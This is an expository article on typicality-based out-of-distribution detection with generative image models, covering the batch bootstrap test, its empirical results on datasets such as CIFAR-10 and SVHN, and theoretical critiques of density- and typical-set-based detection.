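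The test concerns the distribution a batch was drawn from, so it can flag a batch in which every input is acceptable. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a large batch containing only images of the digit 1. Each image could have come from MNIST, but a random sample of that size would include other digits too. Someone looking for individual anomalies would not want this batch flagged. Nalisnick and colleagues defend testing batches on the grounds that deployed neural networks commonly process inputs in batches for efficiency.

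The test also assumes a batch is in-distribution unless there is strong evidence against it. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that a safety-critical application should instead assume a batch is OOD until shown otherwise. They did not build that version because it would need auxiliary data, and they assumed access to only one training dataset.

### The algorithm

What remains is to estimate H(p) and to choose ε. Nalisnick and colleagues do both before deployment, using the N training inputs and a separate held-out set from the same distribution:

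1. Compute −log p for every training input. The average, Ĥ, serves as the entropy estimate.
2. Draw B batches of M inputs each from the held-out set, at random and with replacement. This kind of resampling is the *bootstrap*.
3. For each of these batches, compute the distance between its average −log p and Ĥ.
4. Set the threshold ε to the 99% quantile of the B distances, the value that 99% of them do not exceed.

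To test a new batch of M inputs, the system computes the batch's average −log p and flags the batch if this average differs from Ĥ by more than ε. The only computationally intensive step at this stage is evaluating the M likelihoods.

For example, suppose M = 2, Ĥ is 3.4 bits per dimension and the threshold is 0.9. Two images with 3.0 and 4.2 bits per dimension average 3.6, which is 0.2 from Ĥ, so they pass. Two images with 2.3 and 2.5 average 2.4, which is 1.0 from Ĥ, so the test flags them as too likely.

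The threshold must be set on held-out images because models usually fit their training data somewhat better than new data. With the 2018 Glow, even a very large batch of new CIFAR-10 photographs would have been 0.078 bits per dimension from Ĥ, or about 240 bits per image. A threshold based on training images would ignore this gap and could cause false alarms on every large batch.

The threshold also depends on M, because averages over larger batches vary less. For a perfect model of the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the 99% threshold is about 101 nats for single inputs and about 20 nats for batches of 25. A system that receives batches of different sizes needs a threshold for each size, but it can compute them all in advance.

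Nalisnick and colleagues took 5,000 images from the test set as held-out data and drew B = 50 bootstrap batches. They then divided another 5,000 test images into batches and classified those batches. They repeated this procedure ten times with different random splits. Using more than 50 bootstrap batches made little difference. Switching between the 95% and 99% quantiles also made little difference, although the 99% quantile gave slightly fewer false alarms.

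With only 50 bootstrap batches, the nominal 1% false-alarm rate is approximate. The 99% quantile of 50 values is close to the largest, and a new in-distribution batch will exceed the largest of 50 comparable values about 2% of the time. For models trained on FashionMNIST, the test wrongly flagged 1% to 5% of in-distribution batches, depending on the model and the batch size. A dependable 1% rate would require a larger B and plenty of held-out data.

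### Two ways to estimate the entropy

The entropy H(p) is the average of −log p over inputs drawn from the model, so the natural way to estimate it is to average over many generated samples. By the law of large numbers, this estimate approaches H(p) as the number of samples grows. Averaging over the training data instead approaches H(r) + KL(r‖p), where r is the distribution of the data. This equals H(p) if the model is perfect, but not necessarily otherwise. Yet Nalisnick and colleagues found that the test detected OOD inputs much better when they used the training data. The table shows the percentage of OOD batches that the test flagged with each estimate, using Glow models. NotMNIST is a dataset of letters in many typefaces.

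| Trained on → tested on | M | Ĥ from training data | Ĥ from model samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST→NotMNIST | 10 | 69% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST→NotMNIST | 25 | 100% | 0% |
| ImageNet→SVHN | 2 | 78% | 29% |
| ImageNet→SVHN | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet→CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20% | 16% |
| ImageNet→CIFAR-10 | 25 | 74% | 73% |

The estimate from model samples did better than the estimate from training data in only one of the settings compared, FashionMNIST→MNIST with M = 2. Its lower detection rates did not come with fewer false alarms. On FashionMNIST with M = 25, the test flagged 6% of in-distribution batches with the sample-based estimate and 1% with the estimate from training data.

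Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the difference to imperfect models. The likelihoods of generated samples were more spread out than those of real data. In preliminary experiments, performance dropped slightly on MNIST but severely on ImageNet, which is much harder to model. They expect samples to become usable as generative models improve.

A misplaced centre could explain how detection can fall to 0%. Suppose real clothing averages 3.0 bits per dimension, the model's own samples average 3.4, and an OOD dataset averages 3.6. If the centre is 3.0, OOD batches lie 0.6 away and in-distribution batches lie close to it. If the centre is 3.4, in-distribution batches lie about 0.4 away, so the bootstrap sets a threshold of at least roughly 0.4. The OOD batches are only 0.2 from this centre, so the test never flags them.

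With the better estimate, which computes Ĥ from the training data, the test checks whether a batch's average log-likelihood is close to that of the training data, rather than whether the batch belongs to the model's typical set. One could justify this comparison without mentioning typical sets, but they are the reason the test rejects averages that are too high as well as too low.

The estimate can also come from held-out data, so that the gap between training and new data doesn't shift the centre. The choice seems to make little difference. Bomatter and colleagues compared the two options using their flow-matching model trained on CIFAR-10. For single images from SVHN, the AUROC was 80.3% with held-out data and 79.0% with training data. For CelebA, it was 42.0% and 42.1%, respectively. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) cite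 this comparison to explain why they use held-out data when they apply the test to two-second segments of brain recordings.

### With one input, a two-sided threshold

When M = 1, the average disappears and the score becomes

T(x) = | −log p(x) − Ĥ |

The test flags x if −log p(x) is above Ĥ + ε or below Ĥ − ε. Bomatter and colleagues describe typicality tests as essentially two-sided thresholding of the likelihood.

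This is enough to fix the earlier Gaussian example, in which the OOD data had half the model's standard deviation. In 3,072 dimensions, the OOD inputs have a −log p of about 3,207 nats. That is 1,152 nats below the entropy, a gap far larger than the threshold of 101. The AUROC of T is practically 100%.

T(x) depends on x only through log p(x). Two inputs with the same likelihood therefore get the same score, whatever they depict, and so do two inputs whose negative log-likelihoods are 50 nats above and 50 nats below Ĥ. Larger batches reduce random variation in the average, but the test still uses only one model's likelihoods.

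Much later work uses this single-input version, with small variations. Wang and colleagues measure the distance from the median log-likelihood of in-distribution data instead of the mean, because the median is less sensitive to a few extreme inputs. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) uses M = 1 with a diffusion model and replaces the exact log-likelihood with a bound. Bomatter and Gouk use a flow-matching model and compute its likelihood by following each recording back to noise in 100 steps. An approximation error that shifts all log-likelihoods equally doesn't change the score, since Ĥ shifts by the same amount, but an error that varies between inputs does.

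### The annulus method

Flows permit another test that looks more directly for the Gaussian shell. If a flow is perfect, the points f(x) to which it maps in-distribution inputs should lie near radius √d. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, used the distance to that sphere as a baseline score:

S(x) = | ‖f(x)‖ − √d |

Nalisnick and colleagues compared their test with a variant they call the annulus method. It uses the same bootstrap procedure to set the threshold but takes the centre from the known formula for the Gaussian instead of estimating it from data.

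The typicality test uses all of a flow's log p(x), while the annulus method uses only the radius, which determines the Gaussian term, and ignores the stretching term. In the 2018 Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the stretching term gave house numbers their high likelihood, so the annulus method leaves out the quantity that was unusual. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that leaving out this term is a reason the annulus method failed to detect MNIST digits with a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, where the typicality test succeeded on larger batches.

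The fixed centre can also be wrong. For CIFAR-10-sized images the sphere has a radius of 55.4, but Choi and colleagues found that their Glow models mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA to shells with mean radii between 42 and 54. For a true Gaussian, a radius of 42 would be about 19 standard deviations too small. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, their score had an AUROC of 74.4% for SVHN but 22.9% for CelebA, so CelebA images tended to land nearer to the expected sphere than CIFAR-10 images did. The typicality test avoids this error by taking its centre from real data.

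Even with a perfect flow, the radius is a very incomplete check. A vector of 3,072 ones lies exactly on the sphere but looks nothing like 3,072 independent draws from a Gaussian. Wang and colleagues add that a test in this space depends on whether the model has learned the correct mapping, which may require far more data or a better model than producing convincing images does.

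## How well did the typicality test work, and why does it need batches?

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues tried the typicality test on the dataset pairs where they had earlier found the likelihood problem. They trained a Glow, a PixelCNN and a VAE on FashionMNIST, and three more Glows on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They then used the test to classify batches of 2, 10 or 25 images, each batch from a single dataset, as OOD or not, aiming for a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

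The table shows the percentage of OOD batches that the test flagged.

| Model | Trained on → tested on | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | FashionMNIST→MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST→MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| VAE | FashionMNIST→MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| Glow | FashionMNIST→NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST→NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
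| VAE | FashionMNIST→NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | SVHN→CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | CIFAR-10→SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | CIFAR-10→ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | ImageNet→SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | ImageNet→CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

When the model was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, where the plain likelihood ranks most house numbers as less OOD than photographs, the test flagged fewer than half of the pairs of SVHN images but every batch of ten. Larger batches improved detection even more on MNIST digits. With the three Glows trained on colour images, the test wrongly flagged 0% to 2% of in-distribution batches, close to the intended rate.

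The held-out images that set the threshold came from the same test split as the in-distribution batches. Any systematic difference between the training and test splits therefore raised the threshold instead of causing false alarms. A deployed system lacks this protection if its normal inputs drift from the developer's held-out data.

### Where larger batches did not help

The PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST assigned NotMNIST letters almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as clothing, so the test flagged only about 1% of the letter batches at every batch size, no more than it would flag by chance. With the VAE, the test flagged 99% of the letter batches of two. The choice of model can therefore affect the result as much as the choice of datasets, and a developer without OOD examples can't tell in advance which model will work.

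CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, was also difficult. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. Nalisnick and colleagues were not surprised, because they regarded CIFAR-10 as a subset of CIFAR-100. The two datasets actually have different categories, but both come from the same larger collection of small web images, so their pixel statistics are very similar.

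The test failed more severely with the Glow trained on CelebA. The log-likelihoods of celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all peaked at nearly the same value. When Nalisnick and colleagues computed the statistic on whole datasets, the OOD images were closer to the model's estimated entropy than new faces were. Any threshold low enough to reject the OOD images would also have rejected the faces. The log-likelihoods of these datasets overlapped less under a PixelCNN and a VAE.

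Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, repeated the test and measured its AUROC. As the batch size increased from two to ten, the AUROC rose from 91.2% to 99.9% for CIFAR-10→SVHN but fell from 21.4% to 1.7% for CelebA→CIFAR-10. The fall probably occurred because the test's entropy estimate, which comes from training images, was off-centre for new faces. Zhang and colleagues could not get their Glow model to give training and test faces matching likelihoods. If the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images are closer to the estimate than those of new faces, larger batches make the wrong ranking more certain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison may be unfair to the typicality test, whose AUROC should not fall much below 50% when the training and test likelihoods match.

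Another experiment used a version of Glow with a separate Gaussian for each of the ten FashionMNIST categories. It treated one category at a time as in-distribution and the other nine as OOD. With batches of 25, the test's AUROC was below 50% for seven of the ten categories.

### Simpler tests did almost as well

Nalisnick and colleagues compared the typicality test with five baselines:

- Student's *t-test* checks whether the batch and the training data have the same mean log-likelihood.
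- The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares their whole distributions of log-likelihoods.
- *Maximum mean discrepancy* compares the average features of two samples. Here the features were gradients, which describe how the log-likelihood changes as each pixel changes.
- *Kernelized Stein discrepancy* uses the same gradients to check how well the batch fits the model.
- The annulus method measures distance from the Gaussian shell, so it works only with the Glows.

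The t-test and the typicality test gave very similar results. With batches of 10 or 25, their detection rates never differed by more than two percentage points. This is expected, because both compare the batch's mean log-likelihood with that of the training data. They differ mainly because the t-test sets its threshold with a standard formula, while the typicality test sets it by resampling held-out images.

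Resampling seemed to help with batches of two greyscale images. With the PixelCNN, the typicality test caught 56% of MNIST batches and the t-test caught 23%. But the typicality test also raised false alarms on 3% of clothing batches, against 1% for the t-test, so part of its advantage came from a looser threshold. When the model was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the t-test caught 44% of batches and the typicality test 42%.

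The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged nothing with batches of two, probably because the usual approximate formula cannot reach the 1% significance level with only two inputs, however extreme they are. With batches of 25, it caught 89% of CIFAR-10 batches under the Glow model trained on ImageNet, against 74% for the typicality test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect differences in the spread or shape of the log-likelihoods as well as in their mean.

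The annulus method did much better than the typicality test in some cases but failed in others. With batches of two images, it caught 96% of NotMNIST batches under Glow, compared with 8% for the typicality test, and 87% of ImageNet batches under the CIFAR-10 Glow, compared with 64%. It never flagged an MNIST batch of any size, and it caught only 35% of SVHN batches under the CIFAR-10 Glow even with 25 images per batch.

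The two gradient-based methods detected a difference in the PixelCNN's response to letters and clothing that did not show up in its likelihoods. With batches of 25, maximum mean discrepancy flagged all the NotMNIST batches and kernelized Stein discrepancy flagged 99%. On MNIST digits, both methods did worse than the typicality test, flagging 59% and 70% respectively. They also need far more computation than the typicality test, which Nalisnick and colleagues considered too much for online decisions about colour images.

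In *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) point out that the typicality statistic is a maximum mean discrepancy with log p(x) as its only feature. The discrepancy is therefore zero between any two distributions with the same average log-likelihood, even if they differ in other ways.

### Why larger batches help

Suppose the log-likelihoods of in-distribution inputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and those of OOD inputs have the same spread but a mean that is δσ higher or lower. The average log-likelihood of M independent inputs has a standard deviation of σ/√M, so the difference in means equals δ√M of these smaller standard deviations.

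For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold must lie 2.58 standard deviations from the centre. The chance of catching an OOD batch is then

P(|Z + δ√M| > 2.58)

where Z is a standard Gaussian random number. With δ = 0.5 and M = 1, the threshold lies 2.58σ from the centre, so a shift of 0.5σ moves few additional inputs past it, and the test catches 2% of OOD inputs. With M = 60, the threshold is only 0.33σ from the centre, which is less than the shift, and the test catches 90% of OOD batches. The table gives the detection rate for three sizes of shift.

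| Shift in the mean | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 | M = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 2% | 3% | 16% | 47% | 90% |
| 1σ | 6% | 12% | 72% | 99% | 100% |
| 2σ | 28% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The batch size needed for 90% detection is about 15/δ², so halving the shift δ requires four times as many inputs. If there is no shift, the detection rate stays at the false-alarm rate of 1% at any batch size. The PixelCNN's results on NotMNIST follow this pattern.

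This model fits several of the 2019 results fairly well. For ImageNet→CIFAR-10, a shift of 0.6σ would give detection rates of 4%, 25% and 66% for the three batch sizes, and the measured rates were 2%, 20% and 74%. The 20% detection rate for CIFAR-100 at M = 150 corresponds to a shift of only about 0.14σ. With a shift that small, the test would need batches of roughly 740 images to detect 90% of them.

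This model fits MNIST less well. With Glow, the test caught 14% of batches at M = 2, which corresponds to a shift of about 1.06σ. With that shift, the model predicts 78% at M = 10, but the test caught every batch. The log-likelihoods of clothing images may have long tails that raise the threshold for small batches, or the digits may vary less than the model assumes.

The same assumptions also give the AUROC. If Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below a, then

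AUROC = Φ(a)² + (1 − Φ(a))², with a = δ√(M/2)

For CIFAR-10→SVHN, the 42% detection rate at M = 2 implies a shift of about 1.7σ and an AUROC of 91%. Zhang and colleagues measured 91.2% using a Glow model that Nalisnick's group had released. For single images, the formula gives an AUROC of about 79%, which looks respectable, but the test would catch only 18% of SVHN images at a 1% false-alarm rate.

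### What a batch can hide

These calculations assume that every input in a batch comes from the same distribution. If only one input is OOD, averaging can hide it. Suppose an OOD source produces inputs whose log-likelihoods are on average 5σ from the centre. The test catches one of these inputs more than 99% of the time when it is tested alone. In a batch with nine ordinary inputs, the expected shift in the batch average is only 0.5σ, and the detection rate drops to 16%.

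Two kinds of OOD data can also cancel each other out when they are mixed in a batch. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and batches of ten, Zhang and colleagues found an AUROC of 99.9% for SVHN and 100% for CelebA, but only 52.8% for an equal mixture of the two. SVHN images had higher likelihoods than the training images and CelebA images had lower ones, so the average over a mixed batch ended up near the training average. Detection of the mixture was worse with batches of ten than with batches of five, which gave an AUROC of 60.8%. The test takes the absolute value only after averaging, so it cannot prevent this cancellation.

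Batches suit problems where a whole group of inputs changes together. Zhang and colleagues list unusual clusters of galaxies and events in particle physics as examples of group anomalies. A new camera or hospital scanner could also affect every image taken afterward.

### Why deployed systems usually test single inputs

Many other applications need a separate decision for each input. Zhang and colleagues' examples include fraud, network intrusion, malware and medical anomalies. A bank must decide whether to block a particular payment, and finding that a batch of 25 payments looks unusual on average does not identify the fraudulent one. Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, suggest that a model could decline to make predictions on OOD inputs, which also requires identifying the individual inputs that are OOD.

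A system that batches requests only to save computation may combine inputs from many unrelated users, and a single anomaly can go undetected in such a mixture. The system could instead wait for several inputs from one source, but a patient or customer may need an answer immediately.

Bergamin and colleagues call the single-input case (M = 1) the hardest setting and the main focus of recent work. They also give a simple way to calibrate the test for it. A developer computes T(x) for every held-out input instead of drawing bootstrap batches. A new input's *p-value* is the share of held-out inputs with a larger T(x) than its own. If 40 of 5,000 held-out images have a larger T(x) than a new image, the p-value is 0.8%, and the test flags the new image at the 1% level.

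Testing inputs separately also means making many more decisions. A 1% false-alarm rate produces about 100 false alarms for every 10,000 normal inputs, which could easily outnumber the real anomalies. With p-values, an operator can apply standard corrections that limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs, but these do not make the test better at separating OOD inputs from normal ones.

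Song and colleagues found that two-sided tests on single likelihoods did not detect OOD inputs effectively. Their test ranks a new input's likelihood among those of the training data and flags the input if its rank is too far from the middle. Using ranks avoids estimating the entropy, but the test still can't separate OOD inputs from in-distribution ones when their likelihoods overlap. In their example, a RealNVP assigned nearly identical likelihoods to FashionMNIST and KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters.

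### A better density model at M = 1

Researchers have since applied the single-input test to other models, including VAEs and flow-matching models. In January 2025, *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* used it with cascaded diffusion models, which generate a small, coarse image first and then add detail. The likelihood of such a model is usually hard to compute because many different coarse images could lead to the same final image.

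The paper's solution is to split each image with a reversible transform that preserves volume. One version uses a *wavelet transform*, which separates a 32 × 32 image into a 16 × 16 coarse image and a set of edge details. The log-likelihood of the whole image is then the log-likelihood of the coarse image plus that of the details given the coarse image. For OOD detection, the paper estimates its bound on the log-likelihood from 20 randomly sampled terms to save computation.

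Trained on CIFAR-10, the wavelet model reached an AUROC of 74% on SVHN. A second version that separates coarse and fine detail differently reached 71%, and an earlier diffusion model without the cascade reached 53%. The wavelet model was also the best density model of the three, at 2.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 compared with 2.49 for the earlier model. All three detected random noise perfectly, and the two cascaded models also perfectly detected images of a single colour. The wavelet model's average of 92% over the three kinds of OOD data is therefore high largely because two of them are easy artificial cases.

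For comparison, the paper quotes an AUROC of 46% on SVHN for an earlier typicality test, far below the 79% that the bell-curve calculation gives for single images with the 2019 Glow. Although the 79% was not measured, both figures are for the same pair of datasets, so much of the gap probably comes from the models and how the researchers trained and evaluated them. Even with an AUROC of 74%, the wavelet model ranks a photograph as more OOD than a house number in about a quarter of pairs.

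## Is membership of the typical set the right thing to test?

The typicality test can work only if OOD data lie outside the model's typical set. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, argues that plausible samples from a distribution should belong to its typical set, but that many implausible ones belong to it too. A fair coin is the simplest example. Every sequence of N flips has probability 2⁻ᴺ, so its −log₂ p is exactly N bits, which is also the entropy. The typical set therefore contains every possible sequence, including a thousand heads in a row. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) makes the same point with the alternating sequence 101010…

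Theis explains why the typical set of a biased source can contain many implausible sequences, even though it is a tiny fraction of all sequences. The set has at most 2^(N(H+ε)) members, where N is the sequence length, H is the entropy per symbol and ε is the tolerance. Increasing ε by 1/N adds 1 to the exponent, so the set can double in size while a code for it needs only one more bit per sequence. Most of its members may then be sequences that the source almost never produces.

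### Inputs that always pass

Under a standard Gaussian model, the statistic for a single input is ½ |‖x‖² − d|. If each coordinate of x is +1 or −1 at random, ‖x‖² equals d and the statistic is zero, both for single vectors and for batches. No threshold can flag these vectors, although a real Gaussian sample would never consist of just two values. The score ranks all of them as more typical than real Gaussian samples, so its AUROC is 0%.

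The test also fails when the values are only close to ±1, for example when each coordinate varies around 0.995 or −0.995 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which keeps its mean square at 1. In 3,072 dimensions, this distribution's divergence from the model is about 4,900 nats, but its entropy is lower than the model's by the same amount. The two cancel, so the statistic tends to zero in large batches. For single inputs, the AUROC is about 9%.

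Wang and colleagues construct an input with an obvious pattern by picking a random point on a circle of radius √2 and repeating its two coordinates through the whole vector. With 3,072 dimensions, the input would contain the same pair of numbers 1,536 times, but it would pass because its squared length would be exactly d. Theis similarly points out that if someone tries to make an image more realistic by optimising its typicality under a Gaussian, the optimisation adjusts only the contrast and leaves the pixels as correlated as before.

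Real datasets can also pass the typicality test. The flow-matching model that Bomatter and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 gave CelebA faces log-likelihoods that overlapped heavily with those of CIFAR-10 photographs and were more concentrated. The faces therefore tended to lie closer to the average than the photographs, which explains the AUROC of 42%. In the comparison with SVHN, CIFAR-10 contained both the most likely and the least likely images, and the images that the typicality score ranked as most OOD were CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds.

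Theis also considers *strong typicality*, which requires every possible value to occur in a sequence about as often as its probability predicts. This would exclude a thousand heads in a row, but it does not help with a single input. The observed value x has frequency 1, which differs from its probability by 1 − P(x). All other values have frequency 0, and their probabilities add up to 1 − P(x). The total discrepancy is therefore 2 − 2P(x), so the test again measures only probability. One could treat an image as a sequence of small patches, but that would ignore the dependence between patches and assume that every image has the statistics of the whole dataset.

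### The 2019 consistency claim

A test is *consistent* if its chance of detecting a wrong distribution approaches 100% as the batch grows. Nalisnick and colleagues claimed that the typicality test is consistent except when the typical set of the OOD distribution q lies inside that of the model p. They considered this exception reasonable, and added that higher-entropy models have larger typical sets, which makes such failures more likely.

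The proof assumes, for contradiction, that q's typical set does not lie inside p's but the statistic still tends to zero. The average of −log p over inputs from q must then equal H(p). The proof concludes that, for large enough batches, every typical sequence of q is also typical for p, which contradicts the assumption.

An example with three symbols shows that this last step does not follow. Let p produce A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so that −log₂ p is 1, 2 and 2 bits and the entropy is 1.5 bits. Let q produce A and B with probability 1/2 each, and never C. Symbols from q also average 1.5 bits under p, so the statistic tends to zero. But q gives all sequences of As and Bs of a given length the same probability, so all of them are typical for q, including a long run of As. That run averages 1 bit per symbol under p, so it is not typical for p. So the exception does not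 apply, but the test still fails.

The test fails in large batches whenever the average of −log p over q equals H(p), regardless of which typical set contains the other. This condition is much easier to meet. In the Gaussian example, suppose half of a batch lies at the centre and half at radius √(2d). Each input is 1,536 nats from the entropy, far beyond the single-input threshold of 101, but the batch average equals the entropy exactly. The test nearly missed the earlier mixture of SVHN and CelebA images for the same reason.

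Nalisnick and colleagues used their exception to explain the low detection rate for CIFAR-100. The exception requires the OOD data's typical set to lie inside the model's. They believed that CIFAR-10 was a subset of CIFAR-100, but even if it were, that would be the opposite relationship. The nearly equal average likelihoods of the two datasets are enough to explain the result.

### The choice of coordinates

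Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object to density-based detection even when the model is perfect. They argue that converting an image into another format with an invertible function preserves its information, so an ideal classifier should give both versions the same label. Likewise, they propose that with unlimited data and model capacity, no continuous invertible change of representation should alter which inputs count as anomalies.

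The typicality test violates this principle because a transformation changes densities wherever it stretches or squeezes space. In their clearest example, Le Lan and Dinh map the data to a uniform distribution. In one dimension, the map replaces each value with its percentile. For a standard Gaussian, 0 becomes 0.5 and 5 becomes about 0.9999997. In higher dimensions, the map replaces each coordinate with its percentile given the coordinates before it. If the original density is positive throughout a convex region, the result is uniform on a cube, with density 1 everywhere.

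The density is 1 everywhere in the cube, so −log p is zero at every point and the entropy is also zero. The typicality statistic is therefore zero for every input and every batch. An input that was 5 standard deviations from the mean is now as typical as the mean, although the map is reversible and has lost no information.

Other maps can make the test wrong instead of uninformative. Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing a single coordinate can give every point almost any chosen density. They use this to assign density 0.1 to a region of ordinary inputs and density 1 everywhere else. If the region has probability α, the entropy is 2.3α nats, and the typicality statistic is 2.3(1 − α) inside the region and 2.3α outside it. When α is below one half, the test ranks these ordinary inputs as more OOD than any true anomaly.

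The problem remains even if the overall distribution is fixed in advance. Le Lan and Dinh show how to swap the densities of any two points in two or more dimensions without changing the distribution. Their map rotates a small region so that the two points switch places. Two perfect flows could therefore map different inputs to the Gaussian shell, which is another problem for the annulus method. The typicality test avoids this ambiguity because all perfect flows agree on p(x) in pixel coordinates, but this works only because the coordinates have already been chosen.

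Nobody would deliberately store images in such contrived formats, but Le Lan and Dinh reply that cameras, image processing and downsampling also transform images, and that engineers rarely choose these steps with anomaly detection in mind. The earlier conversion of CIFAR-10 images to hue, saturation and value is an ordinary example. Rescaling every pixel would be harmless, since it shifts all log-likelihoods equally.

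Le Lan and Dinh also constructed an example using ordinary pixel colours. Almost all the pixels are near-black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The white pixels occupy a volume 1,000 times smaller than the near-black ones, so both groups have a density of about 0.001, while the grey has 0.0001. Both the density rule and the single-input typicality test flag only the grey pixels, although a person would pick out the white ones. The example only partly counts against the two methods, since the grey pixels really are rarer than the white ones.

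The argument applies less directly to models that assign probabilities to whole-number pixel values, because relabelling discrete values does not change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of categories can be just as arbitrary; for example, different ways of splitting text into tokens can give different probabilities. They see more promise in ratios of two densities, because stretching space multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels out. But a ratio needs a second, background distribution, and choosing one amounts to guessing what anomalies look like.

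### No score detects everything

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that such assumptions are unavoidable. For practically any score, there are OOD distributions on which it does no better than chance, even if it is computed with perfect knowledge of the in-distribution p.

The proof groups together all inputs that have the same score. A score reduces an image to one number, so a group normally contains many images. It then constructs a distribution q that gives each group the same total probability as p does, but moves probability between the inputs within a group. Although q differs from p, their scores have the same distribution. Every threshold therefore flags the same share of inputs from p and q, so the AUROC is 50%.

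In the three-symbol source, B and C have the same probability under p, and q moves all of C's probability to B. In their own example, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath take samples from a two-dimensional Gaussian and move each one to a diagonal line, keeping its distance from the centre. The samples no longer fill the plane, but their log-densities under the Gaussian have the same distribution as before, and so do their typicality scores.

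Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath add that the typicality test is no better than chance whenever the plain likelihood is no better than chance. This is true if in-distribution and OOD inputs have identical distributions of log-likelihoods, as in their example, but it can be false when the plain likelihood merely has an AUROC of 50%. If half of the OOD inputs have much higher likelihoods than the in-distribution inputs and half have much lower ones, the plain likelihood has an AUROC of 50%, while the single-input typicality test has one near 100%.

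The theorem covers every score that assigns a number to a single input, so it gives no reason to prefer another such score to typicality. But it means that a claim about a detector's performance is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of OOD data.

### Is the typical set an arbitrary choice?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also criticise what they call the *typical set hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, OOD data such as images of house numbers can have high density under the true distribution of the training data, yet lie in regions with very little probability mass, so a detector should test whether an input belongs to the typical set. They acknowledge that Nalisnick and colleagues wrote about the model's typical set, and that later authors extended the idea to the true distribution.

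The typical set is small and holds nearly all the probability, which is a common argument for using it, but many other sets have both properties. For example, if independent coin flips each have a 75% chance of heads, the typical set contains sequences with about 75% heads, so it excludes the sequence of all heads. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. With 100 flips, the all-heads sequence is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads.

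The typical set is distinctive in that its members all have roughly the same probability. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath see no reason why OOD detection should require this. One could reply that a broken coin-flipping machine is far more likely to produce 100 heads than one particular mixed sequence. That is a sensible reason to exclude the all-heads sequence, but it relies on an assumption about how OOD data arise.

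Theis develops this reply into a measure of realism. Both probability and typicality describe x on the assumption that it came from P, which is the very thing in doubt. Theis proposes the score

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

where K(x), the *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x. A thousand fair coin flips have a −log₂ P of 1,000 bits whatever the result. A program that prints a thousand heads is very short, so U is close to 1,000. A normal random sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so U is close to zero. No algorithm can compute K(x) exactly. The complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues has the same form, with the size of a compressed file instead of K(x).

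### The case for estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath point out that if house numbers have positive density under the true distribution behind CIFAR-10, no detector could separate the two datasets perfectly, since some inputs could have come from either. A wrong model could also detect OOD data better than the true distribution does. They demonstrated this by treating a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as the truth and training a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fitted held-out samples less well than the true model (3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45) but detected CelebA better, with an AUROC of 98% compared with 96%.

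They find it more plausible that the two distributions do not overlap at all, so that the high likelihoods of house numbers are model errors, as described earlier. These errors can be very small in terms of probability. Suppose the in-distribution data consist of a million equally likely items, and there are 10,000 OOD items that should have probability zero. A model takes 1% of the probability from the first group and spreads it evenly over the second:

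- Each in-distribution item now has probability 0.99 × 10⁻⁶.
- Each OOD item has probability 10⁻⁶, which is slightly higher.

The likelihood therefore ranks every OOD item as less OOD than every in-distribution item. Yet 99% of the model's samples are in-distribution, and its average log-likelihood on in-distribution data has fallen by only 0.01 nats. If there were 100 OOD items, they would need only 0.01% of the model's probability between them for each to be as probable as an in-distribution item. If they had 1%, each would be about 100 times as probable as an in-distribution item.

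Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think real image distributions may differ in a similar way, because smooth images occupy far less volume than textured ones. Maximising likelihood heavily penalises a model for giving almost no density to real data, but penalises it only slightly for spreading a little probability elsewhere.

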